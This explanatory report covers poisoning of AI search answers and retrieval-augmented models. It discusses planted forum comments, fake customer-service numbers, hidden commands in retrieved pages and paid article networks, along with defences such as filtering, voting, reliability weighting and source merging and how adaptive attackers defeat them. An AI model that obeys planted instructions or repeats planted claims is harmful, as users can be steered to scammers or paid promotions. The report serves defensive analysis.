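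Penalties also deter some publishers more than others. Google says that a site may improve after it makes changes, if the automated systems learn over months that it complies. A firm that breaks the rules on its own website therefore risks losing traffic for months. A vendor that posts through accounts with hardly any followers, as the Chinese network does, loses little by abandoning one, and its client's website may have broken no rule.

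### Borrowed reputation

Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This gives text on a respected site an advantage, whether its author hacked the site or paid for the space.

Google's site reputation policy, introduced in 2024, applies when a site hosts third-party content mainly because the site already ranks well. One of Google's examples is a page of sponsored payday-loan reviews on an educational site. Reviewers consider whether the page looks like the rest of the site, whether its quality is similar, who is listed as the author and whether copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google says it would probably act against an unsigned article on a business publication's site if the article linked to a CBD oil seller, copied the seller's text and could not be reached from the site's menus.

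The policy exempts press-release services and sites designed for user-generated content, because they normally publish other people's text. Yet Google's AI results about hair-transplant clinics drew on promotional press releases, and the Cornell Tech researchers targeted forum threads. Forum posts can still break the separate rule on user-generated spam.

Since 30 August 2026, manual actions under this policy have had no effect on search results in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says the change followed discussions with the European Commission. Google also warned that applying the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, too broadly could prevent it from addressing real threats to its results.

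For searchers in the EEA, Google may instead separate the third-party section from the rest of the site and stop presuming that the two are of equal quality. The separation isn't automatic, and the section loses the site's ranking signals over time, until it ranks on its own merits. A page of payday-loan reviews could therefore rank lower for someone in London than for someone in Paris. Overviews would probably differ in the same way, since they draw on the core ranking systems, but Google's announcement refers only to search results.

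The examples in Google's policy have also become narrower. An earlier version listed coupons on a news site, and freelance work on a subject new to the site, as abuse if the main aim was to exploit the site's ranking. The current version describes a coupon section and a freelance cooking section that Google would probably leave alone, because the publisher supervises both and takes responsibility for them. These examples give honest publishers clearer protection from mistaken penalties, but they also show vendors what a paid section should look like to avoid one.

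### Limits on when overviews appear

Google announced its main limits on overviews in *AI Overviews*, a post about the errors of May 2024. One error came from the query "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had searched for before screenshots of the answer spread. Few web pages dealt with the question seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the overview linked to the company's site.

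Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. Some reduce the number of overviews by better detecting nonsensical queries, restricting overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful, and adding refinements for health queries. Others limit the use of satire as a source, and of user-generated content where it could offer misleading advice. Google also said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter.

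The post gives one figure for failures, a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. This counts harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so it doesn't measure how often overviews are wrong. On accuracy, Google said only that overviews did about as well in its tests as featured snippets, the extracts it has long shown above some results.

Outsiders can check how often overviews appear. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low* reports that the share of queries showing an overview fell from 11% to 7% in June 2024, according to the marketing software company BrightEdge. The drop fits Google's account, but the overall share can't show whether the overviews that disappeared were the unreliable ones.

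Evidence on how often overviews appear for news is mixed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reports that they appeared for 5.38% of breaking news and major headlines, citing March 2026 data from the analytics company NewzDash. ADM+S, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making, describes a study by Shir Weinbrand in which nearly half of political and news-related searches produced an overview. Both findings can be right, because a search for background on a political issue does not necessarily count as hard news.

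NewzDash found overviews for 60.51% of health queries, the highest share of any section it measured, so the health refinements have not kept overviews away from health queries in general. They may still block overviews for particular kinds of medical question, which the overall figure would not show.

Google's handling of data voids did not prevent Germain's hot-dog result in February 2026. Like the query about rocks, his query met the two conditions Google had described, since almost nobody had searched for the subject and hardly any reliable pages covered it. But the wording wasn't obviously nonsensical, and his page presented the contest as real. A filter for silly questions or satire could have worked as intended and still missed it. Google's announcement sets no minimum number of reliable pages, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule failed or no rule applied.

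Google has also withdrawn overviews for individual queries. In January 2026, it removed them for two questions about the normal range of liver tests after the Guardian found misleading health information, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026). The technology site Dataconomy reports that variations such as "lft reference range" still produced summaries before the Guardian published its article, but no longer did several hours afterwards. Google continued to offer AI Mode for the same queries. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* quotes Google as saying it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when a summary lacks context or falls short of its policies.

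Nobody had planted those liver-test answers, but the episode shows the limits of fixing one query. In 2024, Google said it doesn't simply fix queries one by one and prefers updates that help with many. Broad updates are also the better approach to poisoning, because one planted page can affect the answers to many versions of a question.

Google also shows overviews less often for searches where people ignore them, according to *AI Overviews Appear Less Often When Searchers Ignore Them, Google Confirms*, a post by the marketing agency Stan Ventures. The post cites an interview with Robby Stein, a vice president of product at Google Search. This should remove unhelpful overviews, but it is a weak defence against false ones, because people who believe a false overview may act on it, for example by calling a scammer's number, rather than ignore it.

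### What the model learns about its sources

Google has published much less about how it describes sources to the model. In 2024 it said overviews show only information backed by top web results, but a top result can contain a planted claim.

In March 2026, Google began to support more of the code that forum owners can use to describe their pages. It said this would clarify the structure of comment threads and keep forum content from being misinterpreted. A system could in principle use that information to attribute a recommendation to one commenter instead of the whole site. Google doesn't say whether its model receives the information in that form.

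In June 2025, Google announced that it would phase out search support for ClaimReview, the code fact-checkers use to state which claim an article examines and what they concluded. Fact-checkers still publish the articles, and overviews can retrieve them like any other page. In its notice, Google said the change would simplify the results page and did not mention AI answers, so it may have no effect on overviews.

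Google's guidance for website owners also doesn't explain how its model treats an instruction on a retrieved page. The hidden-text rule can lead to a penalty after Google detects the text, but it doesn't make the model ignore a command that Google hasn't detected. The guidance also doesn't explain whether the model receives a site's quality score, the age of a page or an advertising label.

The spam policy's new wording covers AI responses "in Google Search". It doesn't mention the Gemini app, although a page that Google removes from its index should be harder for Gemini to find too. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity have their own ways of finding pages, so a planted page could disappear from Google and still influence their answers.

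### Warnings and user controls

Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes". Users can't turn overviews off, but after a search they can choose a Web filter that shows only text links. They can also rate an overview and report a problem, which sends Google their latest query and its results.

Google's warning applies to every overview, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to distrust. Google also advises users to open the supporting links, try other search results and rephrase the question. These steps can each expose an isolated error, but they work less well against a careful attacker. The supporting link may lead to the planted passage, and scammers have placed the same false phone numbers in ordinary results. Rephrasing the question can bring up the same forum thread again.

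In May 2026, Google began extending preferred sources, a feature that lets people choose sites they want to see more often, to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The feature offers little protection on questions that a user's preferred sites have never covered, and a preferred forum can contain a planted comment. Site owners can also add a button that asks visitors to select them, so users' choices depend partly on which sites ask.

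In July 2026, users complained that overviews gave different answers to questions about wanting only a white doctor and wanting only a black doctor. Google blamed the websites behind the answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). No one suggested that the text had been planted, but Google's response raises the question of who should be responsible for a poisoned overview, because Google chooses the sources and its model writes the text.

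### China's action against covert promotion

Chinese regulators treat undisclosed promotion as a consumer-protection problem. The Advertising Law already required advertising to be identifiable, and Tang and colleagues report that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online content that promotes goods or services without an advertising label. After the state broadcaster's Apollo-9 test in March 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, launched a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. A bulletin from the campaign's second phase named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning.

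The labelling requirement covers the article but not AI answers that summarise it. If an assistant drops the label, readers of its answer won't know that someone paid for the recommendation.

Tang and colleagues note that these actions target individual vendors and articles and include no description of the operations that produce paid articles in bulk. The network they tracked changed its titles after the broadcast and kept publishing. The European Commission's discussions with Google, by contrast, concerned how Google treats websites under the Digital Markets Act, and resulted in a weaker penalty for one kind of manipulation.

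### Whether spam enforcement carries over to AI answers

Google argues that its existing systems also protect AI answers, because its AI features depend on the ranking systems that favour high-quality content and on other systems that block spam. It therefore tells website owners that seeking inauthentic "mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem".

The argument is convincing when the whole page is spam. If Google removes a fake customer-service site from its index, the site disappears from the links and can't feed any overview. Google also has long experience with coordinated manipulation. In the 2000s, pranksters used the words "miserable failure" to link to George W. Bush's biography, which made it a top result for that phrase. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to prevent such "Google bombs" (Fortune, 2024). It could do so by reducing the influence of link text, but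 an overview depends on the text of the page itself, which the system can't discount without losing its source.

Google gives no figures for its claim about inauthentic mentions, and the outside evidence is ambiguous. Tang and colleagues found that larger campaigns did not bring more mentions, which would fit Google's view. But they had no comparison from before the campaigns, so the result doesn't show how well the spam systems worked.

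Critics focus on text planted on legitimate pages. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites the Cornell Tech paper to show why the policy is difficult to enforce at the source. The host in that experiment was a popular page on an established platform, not a spam site. Demoting a thread with 200 genuine comments and one planted comment hides the genuine comments too. Google itself says forums are often a great source of first-hand information.

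Google's limit on user-generated content partly addresses the problem. Xu and colleagues found in their audit that platforms hosting such content received a much smaller share of the links in overviews than in ordinary results. This is consistent with Google using those platforms cautiously, although the audit can't identify the cause.

Google could still enforce its rules even if the critics are right. The rules cover spammy posts on innocent sites, and its systems can select one passage from a page, so they could also leave one out. Recognising a planted passage is harder. Hidden text and hacked pages leave technical traces, but a short recommendation written in the same tone as the surrounding posts may leave none. Tang and colleagues conclude that judging each article's content isn't enough and that a defence also needs signals from accounts and platforms, such as several accounts promoting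 the same obscure brand within a day. These signals would help against a paid network, but not against a single comment from an account with an ordinary history.

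## Filtering and combining sources inside the system

Spam rules work only on pages that a search company has recognised as spam. The system that writes the answer can also limit the effect of planted text, because it controls which retrieved passages reach the model, how the model reads them and what the user sees. An operator can exclude whole types of site, screen each passage, combine answers drawn from separate passages, give some sources more weight or check the finished answer. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from research systems, and much of it from fixed databases. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, says that it may not fully cover systems that search the web.

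### Blocking public platforms

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM, one of the agents they had attacked. They asked it their 176 questions with and without blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from its search results.

Blocking stops any attack that depends on those platforms, because the planted text never reaches the agent. A language model scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and blocking lowered the average only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26. Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and did not search for replacements.

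The researchers call this score insensitive because it mainly reflects how well the model writes. A report could lose all its first-hand advice and still read as thorough. According to the abstract, blocking degrades quality, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak evidence for that. The stronger argument is that forums contain knowledge other sites lack. A more useful test would ask people who wanted to cancel an Xfinity contract whether the report helped them do it. The loss might also be greater for OmniThink, which retrieves fewer pages and takes a larger share of them from these platforms.

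A blocklist protects only against the sites on it. It would have missed the false airline number on the fertility clinic's hacked website, and most of the assistants in the Chinese study reached the paid network through copies of its articles on other sites. Blocking can also deepen a data void. If the only honest answer to a question is a forum reply, blocking the forum leaves only pages from people with something to sell.

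### Screening each passage

Screening is meant to remove only the planted text and keep the forum as a source. One way is to ask a language model whether each retrieved snippet looks manipulative, which takes one extra model call per snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only user-generated pages would increase the number of calls their three agents make by 7% to 11%, compared with 33% to 61% for screening every page.

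Those figures cover the cost, not how many planted snippets the model would catch. That number depends on the attack, since the detector in the earlier tests caught nearly all the planted commands but few of CorruptRAG's false claims.

When planted text is rare, even a good detector can remove as much legitimate text as planted text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 snippets are planted, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, as the detector above did with commands. It would remove 95 planted snippets and 99 legitimate ones.

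A smaller classifier trained only for this task would need less compute. But it would also need labelled examples of planted and ordinary posts, and Zhang and colleagues say no such dataset exists. It would lag behind new techniques and wrongly flag some posts by real users who recommend a brand.

Fluency filters need even less computation. They use perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Some older attacks used computer-adjusted wording that was close to gibberish, so a filter could catch them by removing the texts with the highest perplexity. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 ordinary snippets with 300 of similar length that contained planted text. The planted snippets were more fluent on all three measures they tried, so the usual filter would have removed real posts and kept the planted text.

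Reversing the filter to remove the smoothest text would not work either, because it would also remove text by many careful writers. Even on the measure that separated the two groups best, the planted snippet was smoother in only about two-thirds of random pairs of one planted and one ordinary snippet.

A filter can instead look for traces of the way an attacker gets a text retrieved. PoisonedRAG's texts repeat the words of the question and push one answer. In August 2025, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed FilterRAG, which measures how densely a text is packed with such words. A small language model first answers the question from that text alone. The filter then computes

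density = occurrences of words similar to those in the question or answer ÷ number of different words in the text

and discards the text if the density reaches a threshold, 0.2 by default. A planted text with 30 different words and 12 matching occurrences scores 0.4, so the filter removes it. A long guide with 200 different words and 24 matching occurrences scores 0.12 and stays. But a short, honest forum reply with ten different words, four of them matching, also scores 0.4.

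A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the single threshold with a classifier trained on density, perplexity and two other features. Edemacu and colleagues report performance close to that of the original RAG systems. However, they trained and tested the classifier on planted texts written for the same questions in the same style, so the results show only that it can recognise more examples of an attack it has already seen. A sentence added to a long Reddit thread would be harder to detect, because the thread's other words would lower the density.

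### A vote over five passages

When a model reads all its passages together, one passage can change how it treats the others, for example by describing them as outdated. Isolate-then-aggregate defences prevent this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. The system then combines the answers.

Suppose someone asks for an airline's customer-service number and the system retrieves five passages. The real number ends in 10 and a scammer's number ends in 99. The model answers from each passage separately, replying "I don't know" if the passage contains no number. The system then shows the number that the model gave most often.

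| Retrieved passages | Votes for 10 | Votes for 99 | "I don't know" | Number shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest passages that agree, two planted | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Four honest passages about other things, one planted | 0 | 1 | 4 | 99 |
| Two honest passages that agree, three planted copies from one publisher | 2 | 3 | 0 | 99 |

In the first case, the vote works even if the planted pages contain persuasive wording or a hidden command, because each page can affect only its own vote. The second case is a data void. Four of the five passages are honest, but none of them addresses the question, so a single planted page wins. In the third case, the scammer has a majority because the system counts one publisher three times.

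Requiring at least two votes would prevent the false answer in the second case. But the system would then also withhold a correct number that appeared on only one page, such as the airline's own, and a scammer could meet the requirement by planting a second page.

Voting also works less well for questions with several good answers. If five honest pages each recommend a different restaurant near Austin, no restaurant has a majority. Requiring two votes would exclude an invented restaurant mentioned in only one comment, but also every real restaurant mentioned on only one page.

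### What a vote can guarantee

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the best-known defence of this type, and presented it as the first with a provable guarantee against planted passages. The proof for a plain vote is short. An attacker who plants p passages among the results can add at most p votes to another answer. The attacker therefore cannot change the outcome if, among the remaining honest passages, the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than p votes.

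In the first row of the table, three honest passages give the correct number and none gives a different one. Two planted passages cannot match that lead of 3, whatever they contain. If one of the three had given no number, the lead would have been 2, which the planted passages could match. The guarantee would then no longer apply, even though most of the passages would still be honest.

Real answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It gives the common ones to the model, which writes the final answer without seeing the passages again. In the default setting for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers, but never has to appear in more than three. With ten answers, the minimum is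 two, so one planted passage can't introduce a keyword. With five, the minimum is one, and the model has to choose between the competing keywords.

Xiang and colleagues tested the system with ten passages, one of them planted. They could guarantee a correct answer, whatever text an attacker might write, for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and for 26% to 38% of questions with short free-form answers. On one set of recent news questions, the guarantee covered 38%, while the system answered 72% correctly under the two attacks the researchers tried. For about a third of the questions in that set, the system answered correctly but the researchers could not prove that a cleverer attack would fail.

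Without an attack, RobustRAG had little effect on accuracy for short questions. On the same news questions, the same model scored 71% with it and 69% without it. Long answers were affected more, because a handful of keywords cannot convey the content of several paragraphs. The model's score for writing biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. A second version, which combines the model's predictions word by word, lowers quality less, but the operator needs access to the model's word probabilities.

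Reading each passage separately also fails when the answer needs facts from two pages. If one page names a film's director and another gives that director's birthplace, neither page alone is enough to work out where the film's director was born. Grouping the passages helps with such questions, but one planted passage can then corrupt the answer drawn from its whole group.

The extra calls also take time. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system. The increase is less than tenfold because each call reads only one passage, but it would still matter to a search engine that must answer within seconds. *PRA-RAG* (2026) criticises RobustRAG for the amount of computation it needs and proposes another method of combining answers that has a provable guarantee.

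### Weighting sources by reliability

A vote can give more weight to reliable sources, but the result depends on how accurate the weights are. In the third case of the airline example, suppose the two honest pages have weights of 0.9 and 0.8, and each planted copy has 0.3. The correct number then wins by 1.7 to 0.9. But if the scammer puts the copies on hacked university sites with a weight of 0.9 each, the false number wins by 2.7 to 1.7.

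In 2025, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, proposed using search rank, which a search system already has. The defence has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops any document that yields "I don't know".
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The system looks for the largest set of documents with no contradictions between them. If two sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
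4. The main model reads the documents in that set together and writes the answer.

Ten documents require 45 comparisons. Long answers lose less quality than with RobustRAG because the model reads whole documents again at the end. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one containing a planted command. The short-answer results are the percentage correct on Natural Questions, and the biography results are scores out of 100.

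| Defence | Short answers, no attack | Short answers, command ranked first | Short answers, command ranked last | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, command ranked first | Biographies, command ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

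Both defences work well against one planted command, and ReliabilityRAG loses almost no quality when there is no attack. The undefended model wrote far worse biographies when the command came last. A command's position can therefore matter a great deal, although position made little difference to planted recommendations in the earlier tests.

Rank only breaks ties between equally large groups in this method, so it does not solve the two losing cases in the five-passage example. With one planted page and four that don't address the question, the system drops the four and keeps the planted page. With three planted copies and two honest pages, the copies form the largest group that agrees, even if they rank last.

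For larger collections, Shen and colleagues give rank more influence. The system repeatedly draws two documents at random, favoring higher-ranked ones, and generates an answer from each pair. It then applies the contradiction test to those answers. If planted documents hold a tenth of the total weight, a pair is free of them with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With 20 draws, the chance that at least half the pairs are clean is at least 97.9%. The method is weaker when a planted page ranks at the top. In one test with 50 documents and the Mistral 7B model, accuracy stayed at 72% when the command was in the last document but fell to 54% when it was in the first.

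The formal guarantee for the basic method has three main conditions: planted documents make up at most a fifth of the total, the comparison model rarely errs, and the planted answer contradicts the honest ones. Then the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. But the allowed error rate also falls. With eight honest documents, the model must wrongly find a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of honest pairs, and with 16, in fewer than about 3%. For small sets, a simulation is more informative. When the model wrongly found contradictions in 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real ones, the method stayed reliable up to about three planted documents in ten.

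The third condition is the most doubtful for recommendations. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who promotes a product has to diverge from the honest pages, which exposes the attack. That fits a false phone number, but the claim that Sol Azteca, the restaurant invented for the Cornell Tech test, "serves authentic Mexican food" does not contradict a page that praises a different restaurant. A planted comment in a forum thread would be harder still to detect, because an answer drawn from that thread could list the invented restaurant among real ones.

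The two teams, which share three members including Xiang, also disagree about whether to trust a page's search rank. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades making high positions hard to fake. Xiang and colleagues excluded rank from RobustRAG because attackers can manipulate it. How far rank can be trusted may depend on the question asked. A scammer would struggle to outrank established sites for a popular search, but a new page can come first for a question that hardly anyone has written about.

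The ReliabilityRAG tests don't settle this, because the researchers placed the planted document at a chosen rank and didn't test how hard it would be to reach that rank. They also reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, since the snippets were often cut short. The ranks in their tests therefore partly reflect how well a text matches the question, which the attacker controls. Query fan-out complicates this further, because the same page can rank first in one search and fiftieth in another.

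### Counting coordinated pages as one source

The third case in the airline example has a remedy that is simple in principle. If the system recognises that one publisher is behind all three planted copies and counts them as one source, the correct number has a 2 to 1 majority. Tang and colleagues, who mapped the paid network in China, recommend that AI assistants treat pages from a coordinated group as dependent evidence, for example by merging copies and near-identical titles before the model writes its answer.

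Merging sources is easiest when their pages share text, because the system can detect the overlap from the pages alone. The network's Bilibili articles reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title 1,394 times, about half of them within an hour. In the bicycle campaign, an article on a car website shared a 2,630-character passage with one by a network account, and Baidu's assistant cited both in the same answer. A system that compared their text could have counted them as one source.

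But a vendor can avoid obvious copies. Only 14% of the paid articles whose titles the team compared had a near-identical title on another account. Among random pairs of titles on the same topic, the rate was 0.09%, so the matches are good evidence of coordination, but title matching alone would fail to group most of the articles. This matters because, in Chen and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3 Flash, three invented pages that looked like different kinds of site were much more effective than one.

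To connect pages that share no text, the system needs to know what each account has posted, when, and under which titles, which is the kind of data that revealed the Chinese network. For sites without accounts, it needs ownership or registration records. Platforms hold much of the account data, while an assistant may receive only a handful of pages for one question. Baidu is unusually well placed because it runs both an assistant and Baijiahao. Most other assistants would need the platforms to share the data or would have to crawl the accounts, as Tang and colleagues did. Building the groups in advance would be more practical than investigating accounts while a user waits.

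Honest pages also depend on each other, which is the harder problem. Newspapers print the same agency report, shops repeat a manufacturer's description, and several travel sites may copy the airline's real number from its website. If the system merged pages simply because they gave the same number, the three honest pages in the first case of the airline example would become one vote and the two planted pages another, turning a 3 to 2 win into a tie. If it merged only the honest pages, the scammer would win by 2 to 1.

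So the system would have to detect coordinated publishing, and signs of coordination can mislead too. Local papers that share a publisher may post the same story within minutes, and fans of a small brand may all write about a new product on launch day. The rule Tang and colleagues used accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles. They excluded these outlets from the analysis, but an automatic system might have treated the outlets' own reporting as part of the campaign.

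An attacker could also use the rule against honest publishers by copying several of their pages onto the same suspicious accounts, which might make the system treat the originals as part of one operation. To limit the damage, the system could merge individual articles instead of everything an account has published, and still give each group one vote. A mistaken merger would then reduce a publisher's influence without removing its article from the evidence.

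### Checking the finished answer

An operator can also look for signs of poisoning in the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully poisoned report with the same agent's report on the same question without planted text. The two were very similar. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.86, where 1 is the closest match, compared with 0.72 between clean reports on different questions about the same topic. The other two agents showed the same pattern.

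This is expected when the attack adds a restaurant and leaves the other recommendations alone. A fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question, which might be more alike than a clean report and a poisoned one. But that would help an operator only a little, because the operator has no clean report to compare with if the planted page keeps turning up.

Another common check is whether the cited pages support the answer. It can catch a claim that the model invented or misread, but not one planted by an attacker, who wrote the cited page to support it. If the overview and the cited page both give the airline number ending in 99, the answer passes the check.

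Checking more citations doesn't help if they come from the same campaign. When Tang and colleagues asked Baidu's assistant to rank road-bike brands, 51 of the 98 references behind its answers named the promoted brand or its invented hierarchy in their titles. The team therefore recommends that auditors check who produced the cited pages as well as whether the answer matches them.

For some claims, the system can compare the answer with a source that the attacker is unlikely to control. It could check a phone number against the company's own website, or look for a restaurant in an official business register. The first check works only if the system identifies the right website, and neither would help with the claim that one real restaurant is better than another.

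### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against an existing attack can fail once the attacker adapts to it. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) introduced RAGDefender, which looks for groups of unusually similar texts among the results, and tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. The attack's success rate fell to as low as 5% with RAGDefender, compared with 76% with RobustRAG. When the attackers also used synonyms and varied the sentence structure, the attack succeeded 73% to 80% of the time against RobustRAG.

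These results show that RobustRAG offers little protection outside the limits of its guarantee, which covers only questions where the honest answers are far enough ahead for the number of planted texts. They do not disprove the guarantee itself. The comparison also comes from the team behind RAGDefender, which looks for groups of similar texts and so may miss a single planted one. Shen and colleagues make a related objection to TrustRAG, another defence that uses clustering. They argue that an attacker would try to make planted text resemble the honest documents.

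*TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that combining several defences cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% in a database of 2.68 million passages, one of the best headline results of 2026. But attacks designed to get past these defences exposed what the paper calls fundamental limitations. Defences can fail together when they rely on the same retrieved evidence. In the airline example, three planted copies could win the vote and then pass the citation check, because both steps use the scammer's pages. A check against the airline's own website would be more independent.

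The usual way of scoring defences can also hide their drawbacks. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) notes that researchers mostly count how many known attacks a defence stops. It proposes saving four matched answers for each question, so that others can check both the attacks prevented and the effects on questions without an attack. Suppose a defence stops 20 attacks in a test but replaces 30 correct answers with "I don't know". In a search engine where few questions retrieve planted text, most users would be affected only by the lost answers.
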